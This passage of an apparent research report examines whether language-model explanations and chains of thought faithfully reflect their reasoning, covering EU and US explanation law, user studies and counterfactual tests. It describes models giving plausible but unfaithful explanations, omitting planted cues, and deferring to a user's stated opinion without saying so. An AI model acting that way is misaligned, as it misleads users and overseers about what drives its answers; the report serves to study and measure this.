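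- the chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had produced
- summaries of those chains of thought, written by a language model
- after-the-fact explanations, also written by a language model
- steps that an ordinary program had generated and that were certain to be correct.

One hundred people rated how easy each kind was to understand. Training on R1's own chains of thought gave the best results, but people rated those chains the hardest to understand.

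"Useful" here refers to how well the text worked as training material for another model, which the experiment measured, and not to how much it had helped R1. Still, the result suggests that the same text may not serve both purposes. A company that trained its model to write working that was pleasant to read might get worse answers, and it would have less reason to believe that the working showed what the model was relying on. A separate summary avoids both problems, provided that someone checks it against the original.

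### A formula is not an explanation

Courts and legislators have had to decide how simple an explanation may be. The fullest answer so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

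The agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. This could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down. The agency said it could not tell her more because of trade secrets.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what disclosure would be enough. The expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

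The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of a calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court's summary of the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

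In this report's terms, the Court requires an account to be faithful and legible, but not complete. The words "actually applied" exclude a story like the carried 1, even if it is easier to follow. "Equal weighting" was legible, but it was no use to CK if it didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal. The Court said the agency would have to explain how it reached the result that counted against her.

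The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to Miller's contrastive explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to describe the calculation.

Such an answer is only as accurate as the method that produces it. Suppose a lender requires 40 points, and the applicant with a = 2 and b = 3 asks whether she would pass with a = 6 and b = 8. The lender tells her yes if it runs its real model, which gives 48, but no if it uses the stand-in formula, which gives 28. Both answers are short and clear, but only the first describes what the lender would do.

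The Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must let the person verify that it is true. The Court of Justice of the European Union included no such requirement in its ruling. CK has a separate right to check that the agency's data about her is correct. When a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A judge may therefore see the formula while CK reads only a few sentences. That seems sensible, but it protects her only if someone checks that those sentences match the formula.

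### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions that people make by relying on a machine's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person may ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

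The right in Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring, education and assessing creditworthiness. It doesn't cover an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. The amendment that the European Union adopted in June 2026 kept that date but postponed the main rules on the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a category whose rules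 don't apply yet. Someone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it covers her.

Many systems may be exempt even after that. Under the amended law, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs a scoring system in 2027 and leaves it alone might never have to explain it under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* has the new date for the main rules but still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems.

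### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less explanation, but has required it for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

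The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason. The applicant can probably guess that hers was too short. If a factor is less obvious, she may not know which way to change it. A bank that scored people by a × b could name a and b without revealing that it multiplied them.

The rules are stricter about accuracy. Regulation B comes with a sample form listing common reasons, but a lender can't just choose the closest one. According to the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The broader phrase could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender will ignore.

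The CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI that they couldn't rely on the sample form if its reasons weren't the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance. The circular only interpreted the law, so withdrawing it didn't change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models, though they now have less official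 advice about what that involves.

A lender that used a language model to judge applications would struggle to give accurate reasons for its decisions. The model would readily produce up to four acceptable-sounding reasons for the notice sent to a rejected applicant, but the lender would have no evidence that the model had used those factors. If the applicant's postcode had made the difference, the notice would be clear enough to satisfy the law but would give the wrong reasons.

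## Do explanations help lay users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose a child solves 3x + 5 = 20 and writes "3x = 18, so x = 6". A parent who knows algebra can subtract 5 from 20 and see that 3x should be 15. A parent who doesn't know algebra sees only short, tidy working that ends in an answer, and correct working would look the same. Lay users are often in the second parent's position when they read a language model's explanation. Several experiments have tested whether explanations still help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

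### Trust is the wrong measure

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system after reading its explanations. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and people don't always act on the trust they report. Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits a model's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and flags the ones the papers don't support. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less with the new interface but relied on its text about as much.

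A more informative measure records how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A parent who approves all of a child's answers, or none of them, has the same rate for both and isn't telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation helps if it widens the gap between the two rates. If it raises both by the same amount, it has only made people more likely to accept any answer.

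An overall accuracy figure can hide whether explanations help people tell an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked back at experiments that had credited explanations with making people more accurate. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such a system more often will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

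Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the system was about as accurate as the people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that LIME picked out as most influential reached 88%.

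With the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the system's mistakes there for themselves.

### Five ways to present the same kind of answer

Explanations written by language models are much more fluent than a set of highlighted words. Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation that chatbot users are likely to see. They recruited 125 high school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants usually couldn't solve these problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

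The researchers assigned people at random to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
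| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The shares of wrong answers accepted follow from two other figures in the paper. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted, and p the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right,

wrong answers accepted = r × (1 − p) / p.

With the chain of thought, r was 76.0% and p was 57.9%, which means people accepted about 55% of wrong answers. The paper also reports this share directly, and its figures differ from the calculated ones by up to 1.3 points. In the reported figures, the chain of thought made almost no difference, with people accepting 54.0% of wrong answers when they saw it and 54.2% when they saw no explanation.

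The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right from wrong. The chain of thought raised the share of right answers that people accepted by 15 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers they accepted by at most about 2. People who read it judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same share as those who read arguments for and against. People who saw no explanation judged 53.8% correctly.

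According to the introduction, these explanations also increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 47% with no explanation and 41% to 44% with the four kinds of explanation, so by this measure all four reduced false trust.

These results don't prove that chains of thought help users, either. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and the groups were small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so two groups with identical habits could easily differ by chance by as much as 14 points. All the differences in wrong answers accepted are smaller than that. The rise in right answers accepted, from 61% to 76%, is only slightly larger, and the true margin for chance differences is probably wider than 14 points because each person judged several answers.

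### Arguing both sides

Showing both sides gives users opposing arguments to weigh against the supporting ones, but in this experiment the opposing arguments seem mainly to have made people more cautious in general. People who read both sides accepted both wrong and right answers about 8 points less often than people who read the chain of thought.

Whether that caution helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, so that people who accepted everything would do badly. If 90 of 100 answers were right instead, then at the rates in the table, people would misjudge about 27 answers with the chain of thought and about 34 with arguments for and against, mostly by rejecting right ones. Someone who accepted every answer would misjudge only 10. These figures aren't a forecast, because people would probably accept more answers if they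 knew the model was usually right. Still, arguments that help people catch an unreliable model's errors could also lead them to reject too many of a reliable model's right answers.

The arguments against an answer are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a second model had to write them whether or not anything was wrong. In an example from the paper, R1 correctly works out an integral. The case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to option B, but none that R1 did make. Similarly, the fact that a careless pupil might add 5 to 20 instead of subtracting it has no bearing on whether x is 5.

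Bansal and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea, showing some participants highlights for the system's two most likely answers. A review the system labeled positive would also have its most negative words marked. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In the main experiment, which had about four times as many people per group as Palod's, people who saw highlights for two answers were no more accurate overall than those who saw them for one. Written arguments differ from highlights, so a larger test of them might still find a benefit.

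### Feeling that one understands

After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. People said yes 57% of the time for the chain of thought, 64% for its summary, 72% for the two-sided arguments, and 83% for the one-sided explanation.

A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided explanation. It was given the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. It had no information about how R1 had reached the answer, and half the time the answer was wrong. R1's chain of thought may be unfaithful, but R1 at least wrote it on the way to its answer. Even so, people felt that they had learned the most about R1 from DeepSeek-V3's explanation.

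Feeling helped by a chain of thought was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people said it had helped them, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted only 36%, and they judged 67% of the answers correctly, compared with 56% when they said it had. The order of the questions may explain part of this. People judged the answer first, so those who had just rejected it may have been reluctant to call the chain of thought helpful.

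Psychologists knew long before language models that people overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but lose much of their confidence when asked to explain it in detail. The same paper describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

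Accurate explanations can have this effect too. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which accurate science videos led learners to overestimate what they had understood. Explaining the material themselves can help learners find the gaps. A parent who has nodded along to "take away 5, then divide by 3" may discover a gap when the child asks for help with 3x + 5 = 26.

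*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that express the model's uncertainty can therefore help someone who can't follow the argument, provided that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

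People also disagree about what a model's explanation is. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, interviewed ChatGPT users. Three with high knowledge of language models strongly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it had reached an answer. Another said that its explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer", which is a fair description of Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. Lay users are less likely to know that an explanation may describe a person's method rather than the model's, and Palod's participants had no reason to suspect this from a question about "how the model reached its answer".

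### When the reader can check the steps

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) proposed a reason for the disappointing results of earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, whether or not it sets out the AI system's reasoning. They also think that most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

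In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short list of facts whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

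None of the explanations changed how accurate people were. Neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an analysis not planned in advance, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the model was wrong.

A reader can agree with every sentence of such an explanation and still be unable to tell whether the prediction is right. Studying five to ten hours a week and never having failed a class are good reasons to expect a student to pass. But some students with that record fail, and the explanation doesn't show whether this student is one of them.

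#### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations did better on law-school logic questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. Students who read the model's explanations were the most accurate and the best at reaching the right answer when the model was wrong, ahead of students who saw explanations written by experts or the model's stated probability for each option. The probabilities may have been little help because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

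The researchers also used visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape. In an experiment with 100 students, seeing an AI system's answer made them considerably more accurate than working alone did. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the picture or a set of probabilities to the answer did not significantly improve their accuracy.

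In a smaller experiment with the same type of puzzle, 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer, and then saw an explanation as either text or a heatmap. The analysis covered 206 cases in which the student and the system had disagreed. When the system was wrong, students were right 34% of the time after seeing its answer, and still 34% after seeing the explanation. When the system was right, the share of correct student answers fell slightly after the explanation, from 65% to 62%. Students' own confidence was much more clearly associated with whether they switched to the system's answer. The least confident switched 82% of the time, and the most confident 36%.

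Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations suited the logic questions because both are in words, while a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This is plausible, but the researchers also asked the model to comment on every option for the logic questions, and to justify only the option it had chosen for the puzzles. A student whose model had picked the wrong option on a logic question could therefore read its comment on the right one. The benefit may have come from that comparison rather than from the type of task.

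The experts' explanations came from Bansal's earlier study, where one of the researchers had written an argument for each wrong option. If the students read an argument for every option, the explanations would have been less useful for choosing an answer. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the two tasks also used different models.

#### Errors that show on the page

Readers with no special knowledge can still check some things. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had left the reasoning intact in some examples, and in the others they had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

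| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A reader can spot a contradiction in the text and can check for invented details by comparing the text with the picture. But to notice a missing step, she has to know what should have been there. The parent who can't do algebra might spot that the child wrote 3x = 15 on one line and 3x = 18 on the next. But if the child wrote only x = 6 under the equation, that parent wouldn't know which line was missing.

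The missing steps in this experiment were parts of the argument. A lay user is even less likely to notice an unmentioned hint, which isn't part of the argument, and models almost never mention hints unprompted, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) also found.

Park and colleagues found that a confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. The confident tone had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the model, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed the drop in error reporting.

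They also conclude that people trust reasoning when they agree with its verdict, even if the reasoning is flawed. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). However, people who reported an error tended to report less trust, so the trust wasn't entirely blind.

### Readers who could check but didn't

If being able to check the steps were enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, people would do very well with simple arithmetic. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested this with grade-school word problems. Eighty adults, all with at least a high school education, each checked four solutions by a language model, two right and two wrong. Some saw ordinary written working. Others saw the working divided into self-contained steps and could click to see which earlier steps each one relied on.

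People with the ordinary working judged 68% of the solutions correctly, compared with 62% for people with the separate steps and an expected 50% from guessing. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant. The second group still rated their version as more useful and easier to use. It was about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have been a problem.

The wrong solutions may have been unusually hard to catch. The model solved about 95% of the problems in the collection, so it probably failed on questions whose wording could also mislead a person. No group saw the answers without the working, so the experiment can't show whether the working helped. But it does suggest that people don't always check what they can, or don't check it carefully.

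The researchers who used PaperTrail had the expertise to check scientific claims, and the interface showed them which ones to look at. But they kept relying on the model's text, apparently because checking it was tiring and they had limited time. The visual puzzles are similar. Anyone can count the triangles in a row, but solving the puzzle again may be easier than matching each sentence of an explanation to the picture.

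So the condition needs to be stricter than Fok and Weld's. An explanation helps when checking its steps takes the reader less effort than finding the answer herself, and when she has a reason to check. A parent who has forgotten how to solve equations could still substitute 5 for x in 3x + 5 and get 20, if the child wrote that check down.

One result doesn't fit even this version. In Palod's experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of the answers correctly with no explanation and 59% with the chain of thought. They presumably couldn't follow most of the calculus. Perhaps they noticed contradictions, or R1's working contained more hesitation when the answer was wrong, but the researchers didn't test either idea. The result may also be a fluke, because the experiment was already small before it was split into these groups. People who said they knew the answer immediately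 showed the opposite pattern, judging 80% of the answers correctly with no explanation and 64% with the chain of thought.

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help in this way. Even the false story about carrying the 1 lets a user check that 36 + 59 is 95. So if explanations improve people's judgments in an experiment, that is evidence that they work as justifications, but very little evidence about whether they describe the model's process.

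In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, where users weren't paid to spot mistakes. In about 369,000 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 71% of those replies, the user carried on without visibly questioning it. The answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

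Some of these users may have looked things up elsewhere, which the records wouldn't show. Biswas and Lin could observe only the checking that users did by messaging the chatbot itself, such as asking "Are you sure?" The New York lawyer's question to ChatGPT about whether one of the invented cases was real would have counted as checking.

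## How can an account be tested without looking inside the model?

A teacher who doubts a child's account of how they solved 3x + 5 = 20 can learn more by changing the 20 to 21 than by asking "Are you sure?" A child who balances the equation will subtract 5 from both sides, divide by 3 and write 16/3. A child who tries whole numbers will find that 5 gives 20 and 6 gives 23, so none works. A child who copies the number added to 3x will write 5 again.

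This is a *follow-up test*, a new question that the teacher chooses because different processes would answer it differently. Some questions separate more processes than others:

| What the child does | 3x + 5 = 20 | 3x + 8 = 23 | 3x + 5 = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances the equation | 5 | 5 | 16/3 |
| Tries whole numbers | 5 | 5 | Finds no answer |
| Writes the number beside the x term | 5 | 8 | 5 |

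The second equation can reveal the faulty rule, because x is still 5 but the number beside the x term is now 8. Trial and error still finds 5 as easily as before, so this equation can't reveal it. Only 3x + 5 = 21 distinguishes all three methods.

The teacher has to think of the possible processes before she can choose the question. If undoing the steps hasn't occurred to her, she will assume that a child who writes 16/3 used balancing, though undoing gives the same answer. One reply can also mislead her. A child who balances may make a mistake dividing 16 by 3, and a child who tried whole numbers the first time may switch to balancing when whole numbers fail. Several follow-ups are better evidence than one, unless the same wrong rule gives the right answer to all of them, as Benny's rule for decimals did with multiplication.

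### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A follow-up test can also check an account. "I took away 5, then divided by 3" implies that the child will write 16/3 for the new equation. If she writes 5, her account probably didn't describe what she did.

Researchers apply the same idea to language models under the name *counterfactual simulatability*, the extent to which an account lets a reader predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model's explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation was a bad guide to how the model answers such questions.

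GPT-4 did something similar. It answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, would be hard to find in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten there. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find in Casablanca, it answered no.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten changed questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing. The score is

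precision = changed questions answered as the reader expected / changed questions for which the explanation implied an answer.

On yes/no questions about general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 scored about 77% and those from GPT-4 scored 81% to 84%. Guessing would give about 50%.

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no relation to its precision, with a correlation of about 0.01 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39, so the ratings weren't just noise. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make the model more predictable.

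A high precision score doesn't prove that an account is faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would lead a reader to predict the right answer to every sum, so it would score well on all the sums the model gets right. The score also doesn't show that the explanation helped the reader make the prediction. Someone who knows that GPT-4 is usually right about birds can predict its answer about penguins without reading its explanation.

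### How much does the explanation add?

Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has cut the predictor's error rate by a third.

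They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most of these, a model read a short description of a person and made a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The changed question described another person from the same data who differed in one or two respects. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. The explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap, raising prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

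About nine tenths of that help did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 family. They attribute the difference to knowledge that models have about themselves and other models lack. The difference could also arise because a model that explains a diagnosis may just name the factors it tends to weigh whenever it reads such a case. Those factors are more likely to match its own next answer than that of another model.

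Between 5 and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one question, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The two answers together suggest that the model was sparing the women, which its explanation didn't mention, though either answer looks principled by itself.

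#### When the reader is a person

The predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar task to 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. When they saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Accuracy rose by 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The paper's summary says that explanations "consistently" helped people, but their accuracy didn't improve on two of the seven kinds of changed question. Some participants gave up a correct prediction because an irrelevant detail in the explanation sounded relevant. The evidence that explanations made people more confident is much clearer than the evidence that they improved understanding.

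In the same study, language models gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% by chance. Most studies in this area use models as readers, so their results may be weak evidence about lay users.

#### Which kind of account helps most?

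A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several kinds of account. Three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The figures show the accuracy gained in percentage points, and the range covers the three models.

| What the predictor read | Gain |
|---|---|
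| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| An after-the-fact explanation | 3 to 4 |
| The same influence, described in more fluent words by another model | About 2 |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | −1 to 1 |

The researchers found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and checking whether the answer changed. Quoting the influential sentence helped a good deal, but the version in smoother prose lost most of that benefit.

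The chain of thought did much better than the after-the-fact explanation here, though neither Chen and colleagues nor the study with 28 people had found a clear difference between the two. The difference here may be due to the passages. If a model's working includes the statement that the text never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, a predictor can use that to guess how the model will treat the next question about that office. But much of this information is about the passage. Llama's working raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers.

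All of these experiments use short answers, because those are easy to compare with a prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) discusses longer ones. If a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony. She can't predict the wording, so someone has to decide how closely the summary must match her prediction.

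### Changing the question to find the cause

A follow-up test doesn't need an account from the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real chatbot users, then edits the users' messages to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. So randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system changed only the input names, to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

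Gemma had apparently relied on what the names "max" and "min" suggested instead of following the arithmetic. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error. Changing the names serves the same purpose as giving the child 3x + 5 = 21, because the change matters to one process and not to another. This test shows what the answer depended on, but not how the names had their effect inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim to show that.

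An investigation takes 5 to 15 edits and costs one or two dollars. A lay user can do a rougher version for free. If she suspects her own opinion swayed an answer, she can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning it. A single repeat proves little because an answer can change by chance, which is why the system collects 30 answers to each version.

The researchers also used these cases to test three tools that read a model's activations, including the natural language autoencoder. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that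 changed the behaviour.

That result is disappointing, because the tools had helped auditors discover motives planted by researchers. A planted motive may be easier to spot because it is foreign to the conversation, whereas the names "max" and "min" appear in the user's message. The test was also a little artificial, since anyone who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its effect. The tools would be most useful where nobody can run an edit, such as when finding out whether a model suspected it was being tested.

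### Training a model to pass the test

If predictions show how good an account is, they can also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked a model each question twice, once with a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and once without. A second model read the first model's working on the version with the cue and predicted its answer to the version without it.

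When the prediction was right, the working became an example to imitate. When it was wrong, the first model rewrote its working to say that the cue had influenced it, and the researchers kept the rewrite if it led to a correct prediction. Training made the model more likely to produce working like the good examples and less likely to produce working like the bad ones.

They scored the result by multiplying the share of influenced answers that a reader of the working catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly clears, then taking the square root. A reader who never suspects a cue scores zero, even if cues rarely affect the answers.

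Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The paper's headline figure is 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the reader caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In another example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion in its reasons. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't wrong.

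The other results were much weaker:

- When the changed question was a general variation on the original, with no planted cue, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, even that came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its working.
- Cues that argued *against* an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, were hard to improve on. The score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.
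- The trained models usually lost one or two points of accuracy on the questions themselves.

The method carried over to new cues in favour of an option, but training on planted cues didn't help with the general variations. The model therefore seems to have learned to admit one kind of influence rather than to describe its process in general. The donut working may not describe the old process better either. The model writes its working before it answers, so writing a sentence about deferring to the user may now be part of how it decides to defer.

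Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training material. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to one of the model's own conversations would change what it had done. This also made the models better at predicting the effect of removing a planted hint, although they had never trained on hints. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well from reading the conversations, and a different model trained on the same material did just as well as the model it was predicting. So, unlike Li and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model drew on special access to its own activations.

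Models trained to write free-form explanations of their behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

#### Two ways to remove a mismatch

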